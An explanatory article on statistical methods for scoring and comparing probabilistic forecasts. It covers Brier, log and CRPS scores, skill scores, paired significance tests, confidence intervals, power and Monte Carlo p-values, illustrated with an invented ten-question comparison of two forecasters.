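# Statistical inference for scoring probabilistic AI forecasts

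## Scores, skill scores and the hypotheses a test can address

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance that some AI system will reach a certain score on a mathematics benchmark by the end of the year. Statistical inference for such forecasts consists of methods for judging whether a forecaster's record reflects real accuracy or could easily have come from luck. Much of it came from weather forecasting. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the scoring of forecasts to meteorologists who wanted to summarize how well their probabilities performed, and note that economists later used the same scores to draw out people's beliefs.

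A question resolves when someone records its outcome, under rules fixed beforehand, as 1 (the event happened) or 0 (it did not). One resolution is very little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because events correctly given a 70% chance still fail to happen three times in ten. Judging accuracy therefore takes many questions, and even a long record partly reflects luck.

AI forecasts include both forecasts about AI, such as when a capability will arrive or how likely a given harm is, and forecasts that AI systems make on any subject, such as elections, prices or wars. People make most of the forecasts about AI, but the two kinds overlap when a language model forecasts AI progress. Both are scored the same way, but they raise different practical problems. Questions about AI are often few and slow to resolve, and a single model release can settle several at once. Sample size is less of a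 problem for a language model, which can answer thousands of questions in a day, but its training text may already contain the outcomes, in which case a good score measures memory rather than forecasting skill.

### The Brier score and a small data set

The best-known score for yes-or-no questions comes from a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a forecast p and an outcome x, the score on one question is (p − x)², and the Brier score of a whole record is the average of these squared gaps. Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, and a record of confident errors scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores exactly .25 whatever happens, because every squared gap is .5², as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows with an imaginary fence-sitter. (Brier himself added up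 the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice those of the modern version.)

The following ten questions and two forecasters, A and B, are invented. The last column is the score difference d, A's score minus B's on the same question, so a negative d favours A.

| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's score | B's score | d |
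|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .8 | .6 | .04 | .16 | −.12 |
| 2 | 0 | .1 | .3 | .01 | .09 | −.08 |
| 3 | 1 | .7 | .5 | .09 | .25 | −.16 |
| 4 | 0 | .4 | .3 | .16 | .09 | +.07 |
| 5 | 1 | .9 | .8 | .01 | .04 | −.03 |
| 6 | 0 | .2 | .5 | .04 | .25 | −.21 |
| 7 | 1 | .3 | .4 | .49 | .36 | +.13 |
| 8 | 0 | .3 | .6 | .09 | .36 | −.27 |
| 9 | 1 | .6 | .5 | .16 | .25 | −.09 |
| 10 | 0 | .6 | .5 | .36 | .25 | +.11 |
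| Mean | | | | .145 | .210 | −.065 |

A has the better mean, .145 against .210. The comparison is fair in one important respect because both forecasters answered the same questions. Some events are far easier to predict than others, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's performance with the predictability of the events.

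### Why the score must be proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The report affects only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q.

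Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, use the absolute gap |p − x| as their example of an improper score. Unless the forecaster believes the probability is exactly 50%, the best report under this linear score is 0 or 1. For someone who believes 70%, an honest report has an expected linear score of .42 and a claim of certainty has one of .30, where lower is better. Under the Brier score, the same reports have expected scores of .21 and .30, so the honest report is better. Brier had a similar concern in mind when he complained of weather forecasters "playing the system" because they found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather.

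Propriety matters before any question of significance arises. With an improper score, more data only make an analyst surer that the exaggerator is ahead.

### The log score and the ranked probability score

Of the infinitely many proper scores, the main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic (log) score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores one bit per question. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends including the log score in every evaluation, on the grounds that it translates directly into probabilities and bits of information. In the ten-question set, A averages .65 bits and B .87. The total gap is 2.2 bits, so A gave the actual string of outcomes about 4.7 times the probability that B gave it (1.1% against .24%, treating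 the questions as independent). A Brier difference of −.065 can't be converted into a ratio of probabilities in this way.

The Brier and log scores diverge when forecast probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 6.6 and 10 bits. A forecaster who gave the event zero probability has an infinite log score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast other events.

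Two proper scores can therefore rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite orders, and more data will not resolve the disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen whenever both forecasters are imperfect. Suppose the true probability on every question is 10%, one forecaster always answers .1%, and another always answers 25%. The first has the better expected Brier score (about .100 against .113), but the second has the better expected log score (about .57 bits against 1.00). Both rankings are valid because the scores penalise errors differently, so anyone who means to test a difference should choose the score before looking at the results. Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

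When the answer to a question is a number, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year, the forecaster gives a probability distribution, which is usually scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) defines the CRPS as the integral over all z of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})², where F(z) is the forecast probability that the number will be at most z, y is the actual number, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared term is the Brier score on the question "will the number be z or less?", and the integral adds up these scores. If a forecaster gives even odds to 10 and 20 and the outcome is 12, the score is 0.25 × 2 for the interval from 10 to 12 plus 0.25 × 8 for the interval from 12 to 20, or 2.5 in all. A point forecast of 15 would have scored 3, its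 distance from the outcome. The methods for testing score differences apply to the CRPS with little change.

### Calibration is only a part of accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that it rained in only about half of the cases where the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

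A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In the invented data, five of the ten events happened, so the fence-sitter's constant 50% matches the frequency exactly, yet it scores .25, worse than A or B. A has some ability to tell the events apart. Four of the five events to which A gave more than 50% happened, compared with one of the five to which A gave less.

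Meteorologists call this second quality resolution, which is different from the resolving of a question. Buschow and Bröcker (2023), in *Theory and tools of statistical forecast verification*, write the expected value of any proper score as an uncertainty term, which depends only on the outcomes, minus a resolution term, plus a miscalibration term. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) treats this decomposition as a reason to trust proper scores, since calibration and resolution are desirable for reasons unrelated to scoring. Combining the terms in one score complicates inference, however, because a low Brier score can come from good calibration, good resolution or an easy set of questions, and the mean alone does not show which.

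### Skill and the choice of reference

A Brier score of .145 means little on its own. The skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's mean score to that of a reference forecast. A skill score of one means the forecaster was perfect, zero means the forecaster did as well as the reference, and a negative value means the reference did better.

A's skill score depends heavily on the reference. Against B, it is 1 − .145/.210 = .31. Against a constant 50%, it is 1 − .145/.250 = .42. Against a constant 30%, which scores .29 on these outcomes, it is .50. Against numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, which have an expected Brier score of a third, it is .565. None of the last three references uses any knowledge of the questions. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a proper score that averages over questions cannot give all such ignorant forecasts the same expected value, so skill has no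 unique zero point. They suggest either requiring a forecaster to beat the best of the ignorant forecasts or dropping the word "skill" and comparing scores in pairs. A market price is much harder to beat than any constant, and beating one is a different kind of claim.

The most common reference is the base rate, the long-run frequency of events of this type. If the analyst calculates the base rate from the outcomes under evaluation, the reference uses information that forecasters did not have. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A constant forecast of 30% scored .42 on his doubled scale, while a constant 20%, standing in for a rate from earlier records, scored .44. No constant forecast could have beaten 30%, but, as Brier remarked, a forecaster does not know the frequency in advance.

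The size of this advantage is easy to work out if the n outcomes are independent and share a true probability π. Write m for the fraction of events that happened. A constant forecast of m has a Brier score of m(1 − m). The expected value of m is π, and that of m² is π² + π(1 − π)/n, so the expected score of the reference is

π(1 − π)(1 − 1/n).

A forecaster who knew π and forecast it every time would have an expected score of π(1 − π). The reference's expected score is 1 − 1/n times that, which is 10% too low with ten questions and 1% too low with a hundred. In any sample, the forecaster who knows π scores worse than the reference by (m − π)², and so can never show positive skill against it. In the ten-question set m is .5, so the reference matches the fence-sitter and scores .25, but over repeated sets of ten with a true rate of one half it would average .225. The remedy is to take the base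 rate from other data, such as earlier questions of the same type.

Dividing by the reference's score gives skill scores a second weakness. When the reference's score depends on the outcomes, the skill score is in general no longer proper, even though the Brier score inside it is. Suppose there is one question, the reference forecast is 20%, and the forecaster believes the probability is 50%. The reference's Brier score is .64 if the event happens and .04 if it does not, so the same squared error lowers the skill score sixteen times as much when the event does not happen. The forecaster therefore maximizes expected skill by reporting about 6%. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate, but AI questions often number only in the tens. The problem does not arise with a constant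 50% reference, because the denominator is always .25.

Division also biases the estimate. In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft (2019) considers two equally good forecasters of a number, whose errors follow the same normal distribution. The expected skill of one against the other should be zero, but it is 1 − N/(N − 2) for N forecasts, or −.25 when N is ten. In a simulation with pairs of equally useful probability forecasts, he also found a bias in the skill forms of the Brier and log scores, but none in the plain difference. The ten questions show a similar asymmetry: A's skill against B is +.31 and B's against A is −.45, while the size of the mean difference is .065 whichever forecaster is the reference. Wheatcroft advises applying the statistical test to the differences, since a test on the skill score would too often find the reference superior.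 A summary of the result can still include a skill score if it names the reference.

His other objection is that a skill of 1, the top of the scale, would require knowing every outcome for certain. Suppose A's ten probabilities were exactly the true ones, so that nobody could expect to do better. A's expected Brier score would then be the average of p(1 − p), which is .185 and corresponds to a skill of only .26 against a 50% forecast. The observed skill was higher, at .42. Either A was too cautious or A was lucky, and ten questions are too few to determine which.

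### P-values and confidence intervals

The tests are meant to measure the role of luck in a score. CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research body, treats any score from a finite record as an estimate of the value that an infinitely large set of forecasts would give. That infinite set is easy to picture for rain, because there will be more days, but for questions about AI it has to mean something like "further questions of this kind", and how well defined that is depends on how the questions were chosen.

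A null hypothesis is the claim that analysts try to reject with a test. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For example, A was on the right side of 50% on eight of the ten questions. Under the null hypothesis that each question was a fair coin toss, the probability of eight or more is 56/1024, so the p-value is .055. By convention, analysts reject a null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold, usually .05. This threshold is the rate of false alarms they accept when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true; calculating that would also require a judgment of how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand.

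The coin-toss count also discards most of the data, since it treats a forecast of 51% like one of 99%. A p-value depends on both the null hypothesis and the chosen measure of extremeness, so a different measure on the same ten questions gives a different p-value.

A confidence interval reports uncertainty on the scale of the score. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. The textbook interval for the mean score difference uses the standard deviation of the ten values of d, which is .135. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of .043, and multiplying that by 2.26, the t critical value for ten observations, gives an interval of −.065 ± .097, or −.16 to +.03. The interval includes zero, so equal accuracy remains possible, but it also includes an advantage for A more than twice as large as the one observed. This calculation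 assumes that the questions are independent and that the mean is roughly normally distributed, which is a lot to assume with only ten questions.

### Three null hypotheses

Reports on forecasting records often call a result significant without naming the hypothesis that the test rejected. Three hypotheses are easy to confuse. Jordan and colleagues draw the main distinction among them, between comparing two forecasters and checking one forecaster against the outcomes.

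**A is calibrated.** In Buschow and Bröcker's formal version, the probability of the event, given that the forecast is f, equals f. Rejecting this hypothesis supports the limited criticism that A's stated probabilities should not be taken at face value. It does not show that A is useless. A forecaster who answers only 90% or 10%, equally often, and whose events happen 75% and 25% of the time respectively, is badly overconfident but has an expected Brier score of .21. That is better than the .25 of a forecaster who always says 50%, who is perfectly calibrated but no help in telling which events are more likely.

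**The reference gives the true probabilities.** Under this hypothesis, outcomes occur as if drawn with the reference's probabilities, for instance as fair coin flips if the reference is 50% on every question. If an analyst rejects the hypothesis because A scored better than such draws would allow, they can conclude that the outcomes were predictable in some way the reference missed. This does not establish that A is more accurate than the reference. Suppose the true probability is 60% on every question, the reference is 50% and A always answers 90%. A's expected Brier score would be .41 if the reference were right, but it is actually .33, so a test with enough questions will reject the reference. A is still the worse forecaster, because the reference's expected score is .25 and lower scores are better.

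**A and B are equally accurate.** This hypothesis states that the expected value of d is zero. It doesn't require B's forecasts to be right or either forecaster to be calibrated. If an analyst rejects the hypothesis and the mean of d is negative, they can conclude that A is more accurate than B on average, by the chosen score, on questions of this kind. B can be a constant or a base rate, so this is also the hypothesis to test when the claim is that a forecaster beats a reference.

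These hypotheses imply different expected values for the mean of d over the ten questions. If B's probabilities were the true ones, A would be expected to lose, and the expected mean would be +.035, the average squared gap between the two sets of forecasts. Under equal accuracy it would be 0. If A's probabilities were the true ones, which is calibration in its strongest form, it would be −.035. The observed mean of −.065 is .10 from the first value, .065 from the second and .03 from the third. Evidence against B's probabilities being true is therefore easier to obtain than evidence that A is better than B, and reporting the first as the second overstates the result.

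A failure to reject does not prove any of the three hypotheses. If A's probabilities are true, the expected mean of d is −.035, and chance typically moves the mean by about .05 in a set of ten questions, so −.065 is not unusual. The confidence interval shows that −.065 is also compatible with equal accuracy, under which the expected difference is zero. With these ten questions, we therefore cannot reject either hypothesis, even though they contradict each other.

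A test may also fail to reject a false hypothesis because it doesn't check for the kind of error the forecasts contain. Buschow and Bröcker examined 360 five-day temperature forecasts for the French town of Beauvais, each one a set of simulated temperatures. If such forecasts are calibrated, the observed temperature is equally likely to take any rank among the simulated ones. Over the whole record, a test of this property gave a p-value of .23, which is too high to reject calibration. Splitting the same data into cold, medium and warm situations lowered the p-value to .011. The forecasts were too warm in cold conditions and too cold in warm ones, and these errors had cancelled in the first test.

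Often the record is too short for a test to detect a real advantage. If A's true advantage over B were exactly the observed .065, with the same spread from question to question, a test at the usual threshold would need about 35 questions to detect it four times out of five. Rare events require far more. In *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino found in simulations that showing a forecaster of infrequent events has any skill takes a few hundred pairs of forecast and outcome.

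## Testing the score difference between two forecasters

Four standard tests of the hypothesis that A and B are equally accurate give p-values between .16 and .34 on the ten invented questions. The p-values differ because some tests discard part of the data and because each tests a slightly different hypothesis. The calculations below treat the questions as independent, meaning that the result on one gives no information about the result on another. Questions about AI are often correlated, and correlated questions require different methods.

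### Why analysts compare scores question by question

Some questions are hard for everybody. A and B both did badly on question 7 (.49 and .36) and well on question 5 (.01 and .04). Shared difficulty moves both means together and has no bearing on who is better. Subtracting one forecaster's score from the other's on each question removes it, whereas comparing the two means and their uncertainties as if they came from separate sets of questions does not.

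The variance of the mean difference over n questions is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n,

where the three terms are the variances of the two forecasters' scores and their covariance. In the ten-question set the scores have standard deviations of .160 and .111 and a correlation of .55. An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance and gives a standard error of .062, against .043 with pairing, so it would need about twice as many questions to be as precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for comparisons of language models on the same test. He calls the gain in precision "free", because even unrelated models tend to find the same questions hard.

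Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap is weaker still. If two means have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the means are 3.92 standard errors apart. The interval for the difference excludes zero at 2.77 standard errors if the scores are independent, and at 1.96 if they have a correlation of .5. In CAWCR's example, the mean errors of two temperature models over 59 days differ by 0.9 degrees. The separate intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is 0.9 ± 0.77, which excludes zero.

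Climate scientists have often used unpaired tests on forecasts of the same events. *Comparing Forecast Skill* (DelSole and Tippett, 2014) shows that this biases the result towards finding no difference. DelSole warned in a later lecture, *Recent Developments in Forecast Quality Assessment* (2018), that real improvements to models may have gone undetected as a result.

For yes-or-no questions the Brier difference has a simple form. If A forecasts a, B forecasts b and the outcome is x, then

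d = (a − x)² − (b − x)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2x).

When the two forecasts are equal, the score difference d is zero whatever the outcome. A long list of questions on which A and B nearly agree therefore provides little evidence about which is better.

### Four tests on the ten differences

The sign test uses only the number of questions each forecaster won. DelSole and Tippett describe the procedure in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks* (2016), which is to drop ties, count the wins, and compare the count with what a fair coin would produce. A won seven of the ten questions. The probability of seven or more heads in ten tosses is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1024, or .17. B could equally have won seven or more, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or .34. Eight wins would have given .11, so A needed nine to get below .05.

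DelSole and Tippett also plot the count as a random walk that steps up whenever A wins and down whenever B wins. If the forecasters are equally likely to win each time, a walk of N steps ends within about 2√N of its start 95% of the time. A's walk ends at +4, inside the limits of about ±6. The plot shows when a lead built up, which a p-value does not.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test adds some information about size. The analyst ranks the differences by absolute value, from .03 (rank 1) to .27 (rank 10), and adds up the ranks on each side. B's three wins were by .07, .11 and .13, which have ranks 2, 5 and 7 and sum to 14. A's seven wins have ranks summing to 41. If each rank were equally likely to fall on either side, 99 of the 1,024 possible assignments would give B a sum of 14 or less. Doubling for the other tail gives 198/1024, or .19. (The similarly named rank-sum test, which *Evaluating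 Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) lists as an option for comparing models, is a test for two separate samples and gives up the benefit of pairing.)

The exact sign-flip test, a kind of permutation test, uses the actual sizes of the differences. The ten differences sum to −.65. The analyst keeps their absolute values, tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and recalculates the sum each time. Of the 1,024 combinations, 86 give −.65 or lower and 86 give +.65 or higher, so the p-value is 172/1024, or .17. With thirty questions there are more than a billion combinations, so analysts usually use a random sample of them.

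No two-sided test that works by flipping signs can reach p = .05 with five questions or fewer. Five questions allow 32 combinations of signs, so even if A won all five, the p-value would be 2/32, or .0625.

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, which gives −.065/.0427 = −1.52. Under the null hypothesis, this ratio approximately follows a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, so the p-value is about .16.

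| Test | What it uses | Null hypothesis | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Who won each question | The median of d is zero | .34 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Wins and the ranks of their sizes | d is symmetric around zero | .19 |
| Exact sign-flip | Wins and their actual sizes | d is symmetric around zero | .17 |
| Paired t | Mean and standard deviation of d | The mean of d is zero | .16 |

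None of these results is strong evidence against equal accuracy. An analyst should choose the test before seeing the data, because taking the smallest of four p-values raises the false positive rate.

The t-test tests the right quantity, but its p-value is approximate unless d has a normal distribution. *Understanding forecast verification statistics* (Mason, 2008) gives an example in which seasonal rainfall forecasts for Brisbane had a correlation of .35 with the heavily skewed observed rainfall. The t approximation gave a p-value of 2.8%, about half the value from shuffling the data.

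The sign-flip test avoids the normal approximation but assumes that d is distributed symmetrically around zero, which is also demanding. On question 5, A said 90% and B said 80%. The event happened and d was −.03, but d would have been +.17 if it had not happened. The test flips −.03 to +.03, a value that could not have occurred with those forecasts. The two possible values of d are equal and opposite only when a + b = 1. For other forecasts, symmetry can hold only across questions, for instance if A and B were equally likely to have made each other's forecasts, which is a stronger hypothesis than equal accuracy.

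*Comparing Forecast Skill* reviews the sign, signed-rank, permutation and Morgan–Granger–Newbold tests. The last of these checks whether the sum and difference of two forecasters' errors are correlated. For yes-or-no questions, the product of that sum and difference equals d, so the test is closely related to the t-test. But it was designed for normally distributed errors, and a probability forecast's error can take only two values on any question.

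The authors applied their tests to retrospective forecasts of El Niño. In 2014 they reported that CFSv2, a US model, had a smaller squared error more than half the time when compared with most other single models. In 2016 they corrected each model using its average error from 1982–98, compared forecasts from 1999 on, and found that every other model beat CFSv2. They attribute its poor results to a change in late 1998 in the satellite data fed into the model. A paired test assumes that the forecasts are the right ones to compare and can't show whether the analyst prepared them properly.

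### Winning most questions with a worse mean score

DelSole's lecture recommends the sign test, arguing that two equally skilful forecasts each have a 50% chance of beating the other, whatever the measure of skill. This holds if "equally skilful" means equally likely to win, but not if it means having equal expected Brier scores. Suppose the true probability is 10% on every question, A always says 5% and B always says 15%. Their expected Brier scores are equal because both are off by five points. But A wins by 0.02 whenever the event does not happen, which is nine times in ten on average, and loses by 0.18 when it does.

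With 50 such questions and a threshold of .05, the sign test would favor A almost every time, and the Wilcoxon test would do so about 98% of the time. Both get worse with more questions, because d has a mean of zero but is far from symmetric. The t-test and the sign-flip test, which use the mean, do much better but still reject in 11 to 12% of such data sets, usually because only one or two events happened. Their false alarm rates get closer to .05 with more questions. For rare events, which include most of the serious harms forecast from AI, 50 questions may be too few for any of these tests to have its stated error rate.

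The ten-question set would show the same conflict if two of A's forecasts were different. Suppose A had been more confident on two of the questions it lost, giving 5% instead of 30% to question 7, which happened, and 95% instead of 60% to question 10, which did not. A would still have won seven of the ten questions, and the sign test would still give p = .34 in A's favour. The Wilcoxon rank sums would be 21 and 34, also in A's favour. But A's mean score would rise from .145 to .2405, which is worse than B's .210.

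The sign test counts how many questions each forecaster wins, which is in effect an improper scoring rule. A forecaster who agrees with a rival's 40% can win 60% of the time by saying 39%, so one who wants to win often should generally shade away from the rival's forecast rather than report an honest belief. On a yes-or-no question, the forecaster closer to the outcome wins under the Brier score, the log score and the improper linear score, so the sign test gives the same result for all three. The test is a reasonable check on whether a lead depends on a few questions, but it does not test accuracy as a proper score measures it.

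Log scores make the asymmetry worse because the penalty for a confident miss has no upper limit. Henzi and Ziegel (2021) derive the true probability at which two forecasts have equal expected scores in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*. For forecasts of 5% and 15%, it is 10% under the Brier score, halfway between the two, but about 9.2% under the log score. If the true probability is 10%, the forecaster who says 15% therefore has the better expected log score.

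The effect on a small data set can be large. In the original ten questions, changing only A's forecast on question 7, from 30% to 1%, turns A's log score lead of .22 bits per question into a deficit of .27. A still leads narrowly by the Brier score, with a mean d of −.016. Question 7 now contributes a log score difference of 5.3 bits, while no other question contributes more than .81. The Wilcoxon test counts those 5.3 bits only as rank 10, so its result still slightly favours A, with a p-value of .28.

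An analyst who uses log scores should therefore report the largest single difference along with the mean. Some platforms cap extreme forecasts, which limits how large a single difference can be. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) addresses the problem by using Robert Winkler's rescaled log score, which cannot exceed 1. It found no evidence, by that score or the Brier score, that any rival, including the website FiveThirtyEight, had outperformed Las Vegas betting odds.

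### Intervals for the difference and for the skill score

A t-based 95% interval for the mean difference, such as the −.16 to +.03 found earlier, excludes zero exactly when the paired t-test gives a p-value below .05. The interval therefore shows whether the difference is significant at the 5% level, as well as the range of plausible differences.

What the mean of d estimates depends on what the analyst treats as random. Miller treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, whereas *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) considers only the questions asked. If the true probability on a question is π, the expected d is (a − π)² − (b − π)², so the mean of d estimates how much closer A was than B to the true probabilities, even though nobody observes them.

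With the questions and forecasts fixed, only the outcomes vary. The two possible values of d on a question differ by 2|a − b|, so its standard deviation is at most |a − b|, which it reaches when π is one half. Summing the squares of these bounds over the ten questions gives a standard error for the mean of at most .059. The resulting interval is −.18 to +.05, which is wider than the t-based one but does not rely on a standard deviation estimated from ten values.

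A skill score needs more care because both its numerator and its denominator vary with the questions. The usual method is the bootstrap. The analyst draws ten questions with replacement from the original ten and takes both forecasters' scores on each question drawn. One draw might be questions 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 10, for which A's scores sum to 1.17, B's sum to 2.08, and A's skill against B is .44. Another might be 1, 4, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 10, which gives −.05. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the skill scores form the 95% confidence interval.

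For A against B, that interval runs from about −.1 to +.7, and the observed skill is .31. Drawing the questions separately for A and B would pair hard questions in the numerator with easy ones in the denominator, and would raise the standard error from about .20 to .27.

Bootstrap intervals are too narrow with so few questions. An alternative is to use a t-test, for each ratio r, of the hypothesis that A's score minus r times B's score averages zero. The ratios that the test does not reject correspond to skills from −.16 to +.82. When the reference is a constant 50% forecast instead of B, the denominator is fixed, so A's skill is simply .42 ± .46.

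The interval does not fix the skill score's other faults, such as not being proper. Winkler proposed dividing the score difference on each question by a weight that depends on the two forecasts, rather than by the reference's average score. *Evaluating probability forecasts* discusses this version as a replacement for the usual skill score, though its units will be unfamiliar to most readers.

### Mason's case for intervals over p-values

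Mason reviewed methods for checking weather forecasts and concluded that p-values are of little help in judging whether a score is good. A p-value measures how confident an analyst can be that forecasts have some skill, not how much skill they have. Mason used a slightly simplified version of John Finley's nineteenth-century tornado forecasts as an example. In about 2,800 forecasts, Finley predicted 100 tornadoes. Fifty tornadoes occurred, and he had predicted 30 of them. The probability of getting 30 or more hits by random guessing is about 10⁻³². Yet Finley was wrong 90 times, while someone who always said "no tornado" would have been wrong only 50 times.

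The p-value also depends heavily on the number of forecasts. Mason calculates that if Finley had made a tenth as many forecasts and predicted every tornado, the p-value would have been about 10²⁴ times larger. Ranking forecasters by p-value therefore tends to favor those who answered the most questions.

A further objection is that, for probability forecasts, the permutation test Mason describes is mostly insensitive to calibration. It shuffles the outcomes among the forecasts to check whether they are related. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% to an event that does not happen and 90% to one that does, while another gives 20% and 80%. Their Brier scores are .01 and .04, but their p-values are identical. Shrinking all of a forecaster's probabilities towards 50% in the same proportion changes the score but not the p-value.

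This last objection does not apply to the paired tests above, because they keep each outcome paired with its own forecasts. Shrinking A's probabilities would therefore change the values of d and usually the p-value. The other objections still apply. With enough questions, a paired test will detect a difference in Brier score of .001, which few users of the forecasts would care about. Mason therefore prefers a confidence interval for the difference, and accepts the p-value only as a measure of how confident one can be that two scores differ at all.

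*Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* goes further and argues that such tests are dangerous even when researchers do them correctly. The case for keeping some check on luck comes from an experiment at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, ran a weather model twice with the same science, changing only a technical setting that altered the order of some additions. The resulting rounding differences grew into different forecasts. In one block of 60 forecasts, the altered version was about 2% worse, which would be an unusually large effect even for a real change to the model. Anyone who looked only at the mean scores would have concluded that the setting harmed the forecasts.

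An interval also protects against that mistake, so Geer's result does not show that p-values are necessary. P-values are still useful for small samples, because the exact sign-flip test does not rely on the normal approximation behind the t interval. The most informative report on the ten questions would give the mean difference with its interval, and the sign-flip p-value as a check.

### How many questions a test needs

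The power of a test is the probability that it will reject the null hypothesis when a real difference of a given size exists. Analysts commonly aim for 80%. The sample size follows from two requirements. To reach a p-value of .05, the observed mean difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the observed mean to clear that line 80% of the time, the true difference must lie a further .84 standard errors beyond it, since a normal variable exceeds its mean minus .84 standard deviations with probability .80. The true difference must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors. The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of d, so

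n = (2.8 s / difference)².

With s = .135 and a true difference of .02, the required n is about 357. Halving the difference to .01 quadruples n to about 1,430.

Geer's experiments allow a rough check of the formula. He also removed one of seven satellite instruments of the same type from the model's input data, which raised the average error in its five-day forecasts of a pressure level's height by 0.18 metres. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 1.77 metres. By the formula, detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 760 forecasts, and the same reasoning gives a block of 230 forecasts a power of about 34%. Geer divided his record into eight blocks of that size, and three of them showed a significant effect. Pairing was still essential, because the raw errors ranged from about 20 metres in summer to 65 in winter.

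A test on ten questions has less than 10% power to detect a true difference of .02. A significant result would also overstate the difference, because the observed mean difference would have to exceed .097, almost five times the true value, to reach significance. Small studies that report only their significant comparisons will therefore exaggerate how far apart forecasters are.

We have to estimate s before the questions resolve, and ten earlier questions give only an imprecise estimate. If d were normally distributed, a 95% interval for its standard deviation would run from .09 to .25, and the number of questions needed to detect a difference of .02 would range from about 170 to 1,200. The formula for d gives some indication of which end is more likely. Forecasters who differ by only a few percentage points produce a small s, but the difference in their accuracy is usually small too. A single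 very confident forecaster can make s several times larger.

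## Monte Carlo p-values

Listing every combination of signs, as the exact sign-flip test does, is impractical with thirty questions, and for some null hypotheses there is nothing to list in the first place. An analyst can still get a valid p-value by generating random data sets for which the null hypothesis is true and counting how many of them are at least as extreme as the real one. The result is a Monte Carlo p-value, and the procedure is short:

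1. Choose a statistic, such as the mean score difference, and calculate it on the real data.
2. Generate m random data sets under the null hypothesis and calculate the same statistic on each.
3. Count the number b whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one, including ties.
4. Report (b + 1)/(m + 1).

For the sign-flip test, step 2 gives each of the ten differences a random sign. If 167 of 999 random sets have a sum at least as far from zero as the observed −.65, the p-value is 168/1000, or .168. The exact test gave 172/1024, which is also .168.

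A Monte Carlo test can use any statistic, even if nobody has worked out its distribution. Deciding what data to generate in step 2 is difficult, because that choice determines the null hypothesis. Three ways of generating data from the same ten questions give p-values of .63, .12 and .11.

### Why the formula adds one

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the obvious estimate of the p-value, b/m, is too small. Here b is the number of the m simulated statistics that are at least as extreme as the real one. If the null hypothesis is true, the real statistic is one more draw from the distribution that produced the simulated ones. Ignoring ties, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that b or fewer simulated values are more extreme is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

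The difference matters when there are few draws. An analyst who makes 20 draws and rejects when b/20 is at most .05 will reject whenever b is 0 or 1. Under the null hypothesis this happens 2 times in 21, a false alarm rate of 9.5%. With 1,000 draws the rate is 5.1%, which is close enough to 5% for a single test.

The fraction b/m can also equal zero, although the true p-value here cannot. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics, a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 of them would get a p-value of zero, which would stay zero after any correction for the number of tests.

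The correct formula can't give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), which is .01 with 99 draws and .001 with 999. A simulated p-value reported as "below .001" therefore needs at least 1,000 draws. The test remains valid with few draws. With 19 draws, an analyst can reject at the .05 level only if no simulated data set is as extreme as the real one, which happens one time in 20 under the null hypothesis. Phipson and Smyth point out that using fewer draws only reduces the test's power.

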